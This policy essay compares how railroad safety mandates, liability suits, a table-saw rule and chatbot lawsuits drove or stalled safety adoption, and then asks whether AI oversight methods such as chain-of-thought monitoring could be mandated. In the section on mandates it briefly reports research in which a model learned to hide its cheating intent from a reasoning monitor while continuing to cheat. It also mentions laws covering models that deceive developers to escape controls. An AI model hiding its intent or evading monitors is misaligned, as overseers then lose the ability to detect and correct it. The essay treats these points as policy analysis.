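On 20 August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The crash led to the NTSB's 1970 recommendation, which asked only for a feasibility study and concerned places where passenger trains had to meet other trains. The board, which can recommend changes but not order them, investigated similar accidents for the next fifty years. By its count, train control would have prevented 154 of them, the last at Carey, Ohio, in 2019. CNN (2019)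 reported the board's toll as 303 deaths and 6,800 injuries. An earlier Associated Press count, in KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, also included nearly $385 million in property damage.

That is about six deaths a year, a small share of all deaths on US railroads. The Congressional Research Service counted 7,695 deaths in the ten years to February 2016. Trespassers on the tracks made up 58% of them and people at road crossings 37%, and train control prevents neither kind of death.

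In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that positive train control would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, and would bring $90 million a year in safety benefits. Over 20 years, that is at least $27 billion in costs against $1.8 billion in benefits, or 15 to 1. Discounting future sums at 7% a year raises the ratio to about 20 to 1, because the largest cost comes first. Occupational Health & Safety's *OIRA Releases Positive Train Control Rule* (2011) reported an industry estimate of the same order, with the Association of American Railroads expecting freight companies to spend $10 billion to $14 billion over 20 years.

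For the whole industry, Δp × L in the adoption rule was about $90 million a year, and upkeep alone cost more than nine times as much. Even a railroad that expected to pay for every injury and every burnt-out car would have declined to adopt. By the regulator's estimates, waiting made sense for society too.

The $90 million may have been too low, since it was based on past accidents and the worst possible accident had not yet happened. In 2005 a train carrying chlorine ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. The gas killed nine people and forced 5,400 from their homes for two weeks. The same release in a large city could have been far worse. The crash helped prompt a 2007 bill in Congress that would have required train control in certain circumstances.

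The bill was still pending on 12 September 2008, when a Metrolink commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. The crash killed 25 people and injured more than 100. Investigators found that the engineer had been texting. The president signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October, 34 days after the crash. As with ground proximity warnings, officials already had a proposal when the accident happened, but this one was a proposed law requiring equipment that did not exist.

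The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 gave the railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on lines that had regular passenger service and on busy freight lines that carried gases poisonous to inhale. This came to about 70,000 miles of track. The system had to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement through a switch in the wrong position. It also had to work with the trains of every other railroad that used the line.

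Some railroads changed their routes to reduce the amount of track the law covered. In 2012 the regulator accepted that the law did not apply to freight lines that no longer carried poisonous gas, which by one estimate exempted 10,000 miles. A much older rule had a similar loophole. Since 1947 federal regulators had required automatic controls or signals in the cab only for trains running at 80 miles an hour or more, so a railroad could avoid the expense by limiting its passenger trains to 79.

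### Why the railroads missed the 2015 deadline

By 2015, most railroads were clearly going to miss the deadline for positive train control. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 29 railroads for its report *Positive Train Control* (2015). Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not give a date.

Many of the causes of delay were technical. Train control needs more than 20 major components, including radios, computers on the locomotives, units beside the track and a central server for each railroad. Some had existed in some form before 2008, but nobody had designed or tested them to work together. The central server for the system that the large freight railroads had chosen was still in final testing in 2015. Only two companies made such servers, two made the onboard computers and three made the trackside units.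 One commuter railroad told GAO that some prices had tripled. Laboratory tests found two dangerous software faults within a year, and each time the railroads had to suspend their trials on working lines. One smaller railroad found thousands of defects in its system. Another could install equipment only on Sundays and in four-hour gaps at night, because it had to keep trains running on its single track.

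Government agencies also caused delays. The railroads had put up about 10,000 radio poles before the Federal Communications Commission learned that nobody had done the required environmental reviews or notified Native American tribes. It asked the railroads to stop building in 2013, and they lost at least a year. The Federal Railroad Administration took nearly 18 months to approve the railroads' first development plans. In 2013 it had ten specialists and a supervisor for the whole programme, and a single safety plan could be more than 5,000 pages long.

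Lobbying for a delay took place while railroads were installing the equipment. In 2012, more than three years before the deadline, both houses of Congress considered bills to postpone it. At the end of 2011, freight railroads had fully or partly equipped only 2,623 of the roughly 23,000 locomotives that needed the equipment. In June 2015 the regulator's acting head, Sarah Feinberg, told a House subcommittee that she would enforce the deadline with fines of up to $25,000 a day. An executive of the CSX railroad compared the fines to a bear chasing his company and replied, "We can't run any faster" (Daly, 2015, *Rail regulator says Dec. 31 deadline stands for safety technology installation*).

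In September the freight railroads warned senators that they might stop carrying certain toxic chemicals and bar passenger trains from their tracks at the end of the year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Freight railroads demand Congress give them more time to improve safety* (2015). Fortune (2015) reported that BNSF, the second-largest freight railroad, was seriously considering suspending service. The Senate Commerce Committee (2015) published letters from BNSF and the other large carriers about what would follow if Congress did not move the deadline. The threat had a legal basis, since running an unequipped train on those lines after 31 December would break the law. But it also meant that enforcing the deadline would hurt commuters and water-treatment plants before it hurt the railroads. Congress extended the deadline on 29 October.

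A fine of $25,000 a day comes to about $9 million a year for a single violation, while CSX later put its total cost of installing the equipment at $2.4 billion. The regulator could have fined railroads separately for each stretch of track, which might have raised the total. Even so, the railroads had more to fear from lawsuits after an accident on a line that illegally lacked the equipment, and four of them raised that concern with GAO unprompted.

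The evidence suggests that engineering determined the completion date and that lobbying mainly shaped the terms of the extension. CSX told Congress in June 2015 that it would have its hardware in place by the end of 2018 and the full system running by the end of 2020, and Congress chose the same two dates. Several railroads told GAO that their schedules would stay the same whether or not Congress moved the deadline. Of the five that expected to equip their own lines on time, four had not chosen the freight railroads' system, which suggests that system was an obstacle. Funding also mattered, since three of the four commuter railroads among those five had received state or federal money. The large freight railroads were not short of money, and none of them named funding as a difficulty.

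The freight industry got most of what it wanted in the terms of the extension. The regulator and GAO had both asked for power to grant extra time case by case, to railroads that could show they needed it. The four largest freight railroads all wanted the same extension for everyone. One of them, and the industry's association, argued that a railroad finishing before the others would be at a disadvantage because early faults in the system would slow its trains. A mandate is supposed to remove this first-mover problem, but the problem returned as soon as the deadline became negotiable.

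The new law improved on the old one by giving a railroad two further years, to the end of 2020, only if it had installed all its hardware and acquired its radio frequencies by the end of 2018. The regulator began to collect monthly reports, according to GAO, and in 2017 it fined railroads that had missed the milestones in their own plans. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background* reported that in September 2017 train control was running on 45% of the freight miles and 24% of the passenger miles that needed it, and that 12 railroads had installed less than half their hardware. The freight share reached 66% the following June. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles. It had cost roughly $15 billion, according to Courthouse News.

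During the extra five years, two Amtrak trains crashed on lines where crews were still installing train control. One derailed near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killing three people, and the other hit a parked freight train in South Carolina seven weeks later. Bob Chipkevich, who oversaw railroad investigations at the NTSB for several years, said in 2020 that the industry could have done the work years earlier. He may be right about the decades before 2008, when no law required train control, but his claim is less plausible for 2015, when the central software was unfinished.

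### Couplers and air brakes: the 1893 Act

In the 1880s, American brakemen joined freight cars by standing between them as they came together and guiding an iron link into a socket, where a pin held it. Many lost fingers, and others fell under the wheels. Eli Janney had patented a coupler in 1873 that locked on contact, like two hooked hands, and was released by a lever at the side of the car. Trainmen also climbed along the roofs of moving cars to turn the brake wheels by hand. Air brakes let the engineer stop the whole train from the locomotive instead.

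Hutchinson (2012), in *A Dangerous Ride*, estimates that by 1889 about 95% of passenger cars had automatic couplers, compared with 6% of freight cars. A likely reason is that freight cars travelled over many companies' lines. An automatic coupler was of little use until the next car had a compatible one, so the first railroad to buy them gained least, as with the early collision-avoidance devices. Brake trials that the Burlington railroad hosted in 1886 and 1887 led the Master Car Builders' Association, an industry body, to promote Janney's design, which allowed different makers' couplers to share one outline and lock together. George Westinghouse adapted his air brake to long freight trains at about the same time. According to Usselman (2012), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, technical problems and questions of labour organization and regulation had slowed that device.

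By 1893 the techniques were ready. The historian Mark Aldrich says that railroads had begun to install them after 1888, partly because they made freight work more productive. The railroads had generally opposed safety laws because of the cost. But several states had passed conflicting rules, and *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993) reports that some companies came to prefer a single federal standard. The House passed the final bill by 181 votes to 85.

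The U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* gave railroads until 1 January 1898 to fit automatic couplers to every car in interstate traffic and to include enough cars with power brakes in every train for the engineer to control its speed. The penalty was $100 for each violation. Another clause may have mattered more, because it let a railroad that had fitted enough of its own cars with power brakes refuse cars from other lines that lacked compatible ones. A railroad that lagged therefore risked losing traffic when competitors refused its cars, even if it was never prosecuted. The Act also stopped railroads from arguing that an injured worker had accepted the danger of an unequipped car.

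Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the railroad regulator, postpone the deadline after a hearing. On 23 December 1897, nine days before the deadline, the Commission gave the railroads that had petitioned another two years, on condition that they report their progress every six months, according to Monthly Catalog's *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*. The following spring, 42 companies, mostly very small, had equipped everything they owned, 483 had equipped a part, and 127 had done nothing, according to Railroad Gazette's *Interlocking*. As 1900 approached, the railroads asked for another year and the Commission allowed them seven months, according to the entry for Monthly Catalog's *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*. The Federal Railroad Administration's list of safety milestones says the official explanation for the delay was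 that companies could not afford to take cars out of service during the depression of the 1890s. The law took full effect on 1 August 1900, two years and seven months late, compared with five years for train control.

The table gives the share of equipment fitted and the rate at which coupling accidents killed and injured trainmen. The equipment figures come from Hutchinson, Webb (in *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*) and *Railway Equipment*. The casualty rates use McDonald's yearly totals, except for the 1889 rate, which is Aldrich's.

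| Year | Automatic couplers | Train brakes | Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Coupling injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 8% | under 12% | 1.73 | – |
| 1893 | about 25% | – | 1.73 | 49 |
| 1894 | – | – | 1.13 | 35 |
| 1901 | about 98% (freight cars) | – | 0.78 | 11 |
| 1903 | 98.5% | 81% | 0.83 | 12 |
| 1908 | – | – | 0.70 | 11 |
| 1910 | 99.3% | over 98% | – | – |

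Automatic couplers went from a quarter of the rolling stock to nearly all of it in about eight years. Some of that would have happened anyway, since their share had already tripled in the four years before the Act. Brakes spread more slowly, probably in part because the law required couplers on every car but brakes only on enough cars for the engineer to control the train. In 1903 Congress replaced that standard with a minimum of 50% of the cars in a train and let the Commission raise the figure. The Commission raised it to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

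The Act's effect on workers is harder to isolate than the totals suggest. The death rate from coupling fell by a third between 1893 and 1894, more than three years before the deadline, probably because the depression cut traffic and left fewer inexperienced men on the job. Between 1889 and 1901 the rate fell by more than half in America, but it also fell by about a fifth among British trainmen, whom the Act did not cover. The clearest evidence of the Act's effect is that injuries dropped by two-thirds between 1894 and 1901, while couplers were spreading, and stayed low.

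Deaths rose again, from 163 in 1901 to 269 in 1904, when the rate was close to that of 1894. Traffic was growing and accident reporting was improving, but Hutchinson also cites defective couplers, which the Commission reported on a fifth of the country's cars in 1904. The railroads had met the deadline with badly made or poorly maintained equipment, and the share of cars with defective couplers did not fall to 1% until about 1910. Foreign railways have had similar trouble with train control. After 79 people died in a 2013 derailment in Spain, investigators found that staff had switched off the control system on some of the locomotives because it was not working properly.

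### What AI law required in December 2026

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have passed several laws on frontier AI, but few are mandates in the sense used here. These laws mostly require developers to document their safety practices, report incidents to the authorities or, in one state, allow an audit.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight mechanisms. This is the closest any US statute comes to scalable oversight, and it lets the company choose the mechanisms. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

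A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count as such an incident. Most of the kinds the law defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe already under way. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Near misses, which did little to change aviation, may therefore also go unreported under this law.

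New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, but a company whose framework commits it to little can pass without adopting any safety techniques.

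Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce any serious risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act describes the required results in general terms, so developers can meet these duties in many ways. A separate part of the Act covers high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, and comes closest to naming a specific technique. It requires that people be able to oversee such a system while it runs and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

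European companies do not yet have to comply with that part. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Like the American railroads, companies had a legal deadline for meeting requirements that nobody had finished specifying. Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, but this ban does not require any safety technique.

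The US federal government has acted more through pressure than statute. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give officials access to their best AI models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

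| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it compels | Named safety technique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publication, incident reports, keeping to one's own framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publication, incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Independent audit | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No, results in general terms |
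| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Human oversight, among other duties | In part: a means of stopping the system |
| US pre-release access | Voluntary | Nothing formally | No |
| US export controls | Used in June 2026 | Withdrawal of a model | No |

The fines in the state laws are small compared with the cost of monitoring, the technique that matters most here. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that New York's law covers. Even if New York required monitoring like OpenAI's, with its 20% computing overhead, a developer that considered only the first fine would save money by paying it.

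Withdrawal is a far stronger penalty, since it stops sales and sends customers to rivals. But The Information reported that the Trump administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the access framework. A developer can't tell which safety technique would satisfy officials without knowing what they are looking for. Officials could use the power to stop a release to make almost any technique compulsory, if they chose one and announced it.

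### Whether a method of supervising AI is ready for a mandate

The 1893 Safety Appliance Act worked because it required something that anyone could check and that thousands of railroad cars already had. An inspector in 1900 could test a coupler in a minute by pushing two cars together and pulling the lever. Few methods of supervising AI are both that easy to check and already in use.

A law could require two things of chain-of-thought monitoring, coverage and accuracy. Coverage means that a monitor reads every run in which an agent uses tools, which an auditor could confirm from a company's logs. OpenAI says it now has full coverage of its internal use, so a coverage rule would codify what at least one firm says it already does. METR's earlier tests found gaps, which is a reason to have an auditor check. Accuracy, the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor catches, would be harder to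 regulate. Developers can measure it only against the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought to plant or have already seen, and nobody has agreed what share would be good enough. Accuracy may also fall as models' written reasoning gets harder to follow, so a monitor that passes a test could fail it months later.

Other forms of scalable oversight are further off. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human or weaker AI judge. Researchers usually test such methods on questions whose answers they already know, so they can tell whether the judge was right. But the methods are meant for questions nobody knows the answer to, and an inspector would have no way to certify that they work on those. A law requiring debate would also have to define a procedure that researchers are still changing.

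Train control gives the best-documented argument against forcing an immature technique. A more advanced version, in which trains and a control centre exchange data continuously, could have let trains run closer together and saved fuel. The Federal Railroad Administration once projected $4 billion a year in business benefits from it. But the Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that no US railroad was installing it to meet the mandate, because it cost more and would have made the deadline harder to meet. The deadline pushed railroads towards what they could finish soonest, a simpler system added to their existing signals that offers them little beyond safety. Having spent about $15 billion on the simpler system, they now have less reason to build the advanced one.

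Early rules can also favour large firms. The onboard equipment for train control cost about $55,000 per locomotive, which adds about 3% to the price of a new $2 million engine but nearly three-quarters to the price of the $75,000 second-hand ones that some small railroads run. Some smaller railroads also had trouble finding a supplier, and one told GAO that vendors did not return its calls until a large railroad stepped in.

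A law that punished AI developers whenever a monitor flagged something would give them a reason to train models until the flags stopped, a danger that couplers never posed. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and kept cheating. A badly written mandate could therefore produce clean logs and a monitor that no longer detects misbehavior.

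These are good reasons not to write a particular method into law in 2027, but weaker reasons to require nothing. The systems that railroads developed before 2008 worked in trials, but the companies judged them uneconomic and did not take them beyond that stage. The components of a national system appeared only after Congress set a deadline. Similarly, 17 years after Janney's patent, couplers were on about a tenth of the rolling stock. A developer that doesn't have to use a supervision method has little reason to pay for the tedious work of making it reliable, so waiting for the methods to mature could mean waiting indefinitely.

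The railroad brake rules of 1903 suggest a way to regulate AI agents. Congress set a minimum share of braked cars that the railroads could already manage, and let an expert body raise it as the equipment spread. A similar law could require developers to monitor a set share of their agents' runs and report what the monitors missed. It could leave the method open and let an agency raise the share. The agency would need enough engineers to judge the reports. In 2015 the Federal Railroad Administration had 13 people giving technical support to some 40 railroads, and they took about seven months to read the first safety plan it received.

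## Lawsuits and liability

A regulator has to choose a safety technique, or at least a result, before harm happens, and then needs staff who can check it. In a lawsuit, someone who has already been harmed asks a judge or jury whether the firm should have prevented it, even if no law named the technique in advance. A firm that expects to lose such cases has a reason to adopt early, because lawsuits raise s, the share of the harm it expects to pay for.

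### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where ships could shelter, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. By noon the next day they were in a gale off New Jersey. Each tug lost the last barge in its line, but the crews survived. The owners of the coal and the barges sued, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in 1932 as *The T. J. Hooper*.

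A working radio would probably have saved the barges. On the morning of 8 March, a station at Arlington, Virginia, broadcast a forecast of increasing winds. The master of another northbound tow turned in to the breakwater because of that report and a falling barometer, and three more tows followed him. The evening report forecast worse weather. The Montrose and the Hooper missed it because the only radios on board belonged to the crews, and neither worked.

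Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, and the others relied on their crews to provide them. Judge Learned Hand did not accept this as an excuse. In a passage reprinted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and some owners had thought them necessary, so the court could conclude that those owners were right and the rest too slack. It held the tugs liable.

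The trial judge had reached the same result more easily, by counting the crews' own radio sets and finding that nearly all coastal tugs already carried one. Hand's reasoning has had more influence because it applies even when few firms have adopted the technique. A firm that follows custom can offer that as evidence of care, but it can still lose. If following custom were a complete defense, firms in an industry where nobody had adopted a technique would owe nothing to the people harmed by its absence, and s would be zero for all of them.

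Hand put the test into algebra in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A firm is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Economists usually read P as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, which makes Hand's test the same as the adoption rule without s and b. The court asks whether the technique's benefits to everyone justify its cost. In the earlier example, a technique costing $2 million a year prevents $5 million of harm, so a firm without it is negligent. If every victim sued and won, s would rise from 20% to 100%.

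In practice s rises much less. If victims sue after 60% of accidents and win 60% of those cases, s is 36%. The technique then saves the firm $1.8 million a year, so the firm still declines to pay $2 million for it.

Courts also judge with hindsight. Four years after the voyage, Hand wrote that a good radio could "now" be had at small cost. Many courts also give custom more weight than he did. In malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do. The Washington Supreme Court departed from that standard in 1974, when it held two eye specialists liable for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test that the profession normally kept for older people. Few other courts have followed.

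### Why the threat of a lawsuit weakens

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to fear a lawsuit, and the law sometimes gives richer firms similar protection. An American statute of 1851 lets a shipowner who did not know of the fault limit its liability to the value of the ship after the voyage. The Hooper's owner filed for this limit. Firms are also protected when harm is hard to trace. A worker who falls ill thirty years after breathing dust in several companies' workshops may be unable to prove which company was responsible. If only a quarter of victims can prove the source of their harm, s cannot exceed 25%, however generous the juries are.

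A federal rule can remove the threat of a lawsuit. In 1984 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, in at least 10% of their 1987 cars and a rising share of later ones. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. Alexis Geier's 1987 Honda Accord had neither when she drove into a tree in Washington, DC, in January 1992. She was seriously injured despite wearing her manual seat belt, and she sued Honda for not installing an airbag.

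In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against Alexis Geier, who had sued Honda for not fitting her car with an airbag. Regulators had wanted a mixture of airbags and automatic seatbelts on the road. According to the Justice Department's brief in the case, they thought the public would accept the devices more easily if there was a choice, and that only widespread use of both would show which worked better. If juries could hold any maker liable for leaving out an airbag, every maker would have had to fit one, and the mixture would have disappeared. The four dissenters treated the federal standard as a minimum. They had some support from the statute, where Congress had written that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a firm from common-law liability.

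The outcome depends on whether the regulator set a minimum standard or meant to protect the firm's choice, and firms often can't tell in advance. In 2011 the Supreme Court allowed a suit against Mazda over a seat with only a lap belt (Untereiner, 2011, *Supreme Court Rejects Implied Preemption Defense*). The regulator had let carmakers choose that belt too, but mainly because a lap-and-shoulder belt cost more. A mandate finally made airbags universal in new American cars. Congress passed it in 1991, and it took full effect in September 1997.

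Liability can also discourage a firm from being the first to adopt a safety technique. Carmakers introduced electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, in the late 1990s and 2000s. People who had crashed in cars without it then filed a wave of suits. Brundage (2020), in *Getting Evidence of Industry Practice Admitted in Product Liability Litigation*, calls these "lack of" suits and notes that they have followed other safety advances too. Some of the suits failed. In a case against Toyota over a pickup truck, the jury sided with the company after hearing that competitors' pickups did not have stability control as standard either, and California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 2018.

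The law only partly protects firms that improve safety. In most American courts, a victim can't use an improvement that a firm made after an accident to prove that the firm was careless before it. But the rule doesn't apply if the accident happens after the improvement and involves an older model that the firm sold without it. The rule also usually doesn't stop a victim from citing one firm's improvement in a lawsuit against another. The first firm to adopt a safety technique therefore creates evidence for everyone hurt by a product that lacks it, including its own customers. An industry can keep its legal costs lowest if no firm adopts the technique, which is the opposite of what Hand's reasoning was meant to encourage.

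### Whether liability speeds or slows safety innovation

The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s by what they paid for product liability insurance. At low and moderate costs, firms with more liability did more research and introduced more new products, but at very high costs the pattern reversed. At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. However, the study compared different firms and industries, and fast-changing products may attract more lawsuits, which could also explain the link between liability and research.

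State laws offer a cleaner test, because some states capped the damages that patients could win from doctors and others did not. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that medical-device patents fell by about 14% in states with caps, relative to the rest. The likely explanation is that doctors who worry less about being sued are less willing to pay for equipment that protects patients.

The strongest evidence of a chilling effect comes from the same two economists. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon made by DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Because Vitek could not pay damages, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but its defence cost far more than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other large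 suppliers then stopped selling material for permanent implants.

Galasso and Luo (2022) used this as a natural experiment in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*. Makers of heart valves and artificial joints lost suppliers because of the Vitek suits, which they had done nothing to cause. Measured as in the CT study, implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents on other medical technologies after the litigation began. Patents on the plastics themselves did not change significantly, probably because implants were too small a market to affect the suppliers' research. In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers of implant materials from most such suits.

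A third study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, looks at what happens when patients sue the device maker itself. It found that firms introduced fewer new products in the category targeted by the suits, but other categories were unaffected and the firms kept patenting at the same rate. The suits also seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices. To check that the lawsuits were the cause, the study used changes in the law and in public access to injury reports, which made suits more or less likely for reasons unrelated to a firm's research plans.

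The results are fairly consistent. Liability encourages safety when it falls on the firm that designs the product and that firm can afford the cost. It drives away useful suppliers that earn almost nothing from the sale and cannot test the finished product. But these studies measure patents and new products, not how quickly firms adopt existing techniques.

### Table saws that can feel a finger

A table saw's blade sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. In 2017, American emergency departments treated about 26,500 injuries from contact with the blade, including roughly 2,800 amputations, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023).

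In 1999, Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented SawStop, which puts a small electrical signal on a table saw's blade. Skin conducts electricity far better than wood, so touching the blade changes the signal, and the saw then jams a metal block into the teeth and drops the blade below the table. According to the *Table Saw Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) from the National Consumers League, a campaign group, the saw does this in under five milliseconds, and the device could prevent an estimated 70% to 90% of blade injuries.

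Gass showed SawStop to Ryobi in 2000 and to other large makers. None adopted it, so he started making his own saws. In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, a floor installer, was using a $179 Ryobi saw without SawStop when his left hand slipped into the blade. He sued, and a Massachusetts jury awarded him $1.5 million, although it also found that Osorio, who had not been using the blade guard, was 35% responsible.

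Ryobi argued on appeal that Osorio was attacking every cheap, portable saw. A saw with SawStop would be heavier and more expensive, and wet wood sometimes triggered the brake. Gass testified that the device would add less than $150 to the price. The First Circuit upheld the award in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011). It ruled that the jury should weigh cost and weight against the danger and, as Hand had in the tug case, that a company could be liable even if no competitor used the safer design.

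Osorio also alleged that the makers had refused the device together because each understood that if one adopted it, the others would face greater liability for leaving it out. Neither the jury nor the appeal judges had to decide whether that was true. SawStop later sued the makers for an illegal boycott, but a court ruled in 2018 that it had sued too late, so the question remains unsettled. The makers also had ordinary business reasons to refuse, since an extra $150 on a $179 saw raises the price by more than 80%.

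The verdict did not change the industry. An award of $1.5 million equals the cost of fitting the device to 10,000 saws at $150 each, so a maker that expected fewer than one such award per 10,000 saws sold would save money by leaving it out. Makers also had some chance of winning in court. Wheeler (2014), in *SawStop Table Saw Litigation*, describes a similar case in Illinois in which a jury found for Ryobi in August 2012. An appeals court later threw out that verdict because of improper argument by Ryobi's lawyers, not because of a defect in the saw.

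Some makers did respond. The Osorio jury heard that Ryobi and its competitors were jointly developing their own flesh-detecting technology, and Bosch later sold a saw with such a system. SawStop then complained to the US International Trade Commission that Bosch had infringed its patents. In January 2017 the commission barred Bosch from importing or selling the saws in the United States, even though Ryobi had been held liable in Osorio for leaving out this kind of device.

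Gass also sought a mandate, petitioning the Consumer Product Safety Commission with his colleagues in April 2003. The commission began a formal process eight years later, six days after the Osorio ruling. In 2017 it proposed that a saw should cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the blade at one metre per second, which in practice only flesh-sensing saws could achieve. It issued a revised proposal in November 2023, after a vote of three to one. The commission estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year and bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. It had also examined a cheaper alternative, the better blade guards that the industry's voluntary standard had required on new saws since 2010, and found that injuries had not fallen.

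The makers disputed these benefits. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* warned that prices would more than double and some firms would leave the market. SawStop had promised to license its patented technology for 8% of a saw's wholesale price, but the trade blog ToolGuyd reported that makers complained a fee on the whole saw was too high for one part of it. In May 2024 SawStop sued the Austrian maker Felder over a rival system. Feldman and Dziak (2024) argued in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that the suit showed SawStop meant to be a "gatekeeper", because the commission's staff had named Felder's device as possible competition.

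The Consumer Product Safety Commission, under Acting Chairman Feldman, announced in August 2025 that it would drop the rule. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September, and any new attempt will need a new proposal, according to the Federal Register (2025). In *Acting Chairman Feldman Highlights Key Safety Accomplishments of President Trump's CPSC*, the agency describes the decision as preventing a monopoly. States could act instead, but the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5281* (2026), a bill to restrict sales of certain table saws, got a first reading in May and went no further.

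By December 2026, 27 years after the invention, most new saws still lacked the technique. If the agency's 2023 estimates are even roughly right, this delay is troubling because the device would benefit society far more than it costs. Lawsuits encouraged adoption but involved too few of the injured to end the delay. The patents kept the cost of complying high and gave opponents a respectable reason to block a mandate.

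### Deaths of young chatbot users

AI companies have faced lawsuits over their products since 2024. In October of that year, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. More families then sued. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in June 2026 for releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

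Both companies changed their products soon after the first suits.

| Company | Change | Date | Time since the suit | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Links to a suicide helpline, reminders of time spent | October 2024 | Within days | Consumer feature |
| Character.AI | Separate model for users under 18 | December 2024 | 2 months | Model's answers to minors |
| OpenAI | Parental controls | 29 September 2025 | 34 days | Consumer feature |
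| OpenAI | New training for conversations about distress | October 2025 | 2 months | Model's answers |
| Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for users under 18 | 25 November 2025 | 13 months | Consumer access |
| OpenAI | Software that estimates a user's age | January 2026 | 5 months | Consumer feature |

These response times are far shorter than anything in the history of saws or trains. Software is easy to change, and the stories were painful and public. The companies also faced pressure from government. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the following month. Some of the work had also started before the suits. Character.AI announced its model for teenagers days after two Texas families sued, but said it had already been developing the model for a month. The pressure probably influenced the date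 of the announcement more than the idea itself.

None of these changes concerned how the companies supervise their own models during training, testing or internal use. The closest is an alert in OpenAI's parental controls, which can notify a parent when the system detects that a teenager may be in acute distress, but it is meant to detect danger to the user, not misbehaviour by the model. The suits were very unlikely to change internal supervision, since the families had no reason to complain about internal testing.

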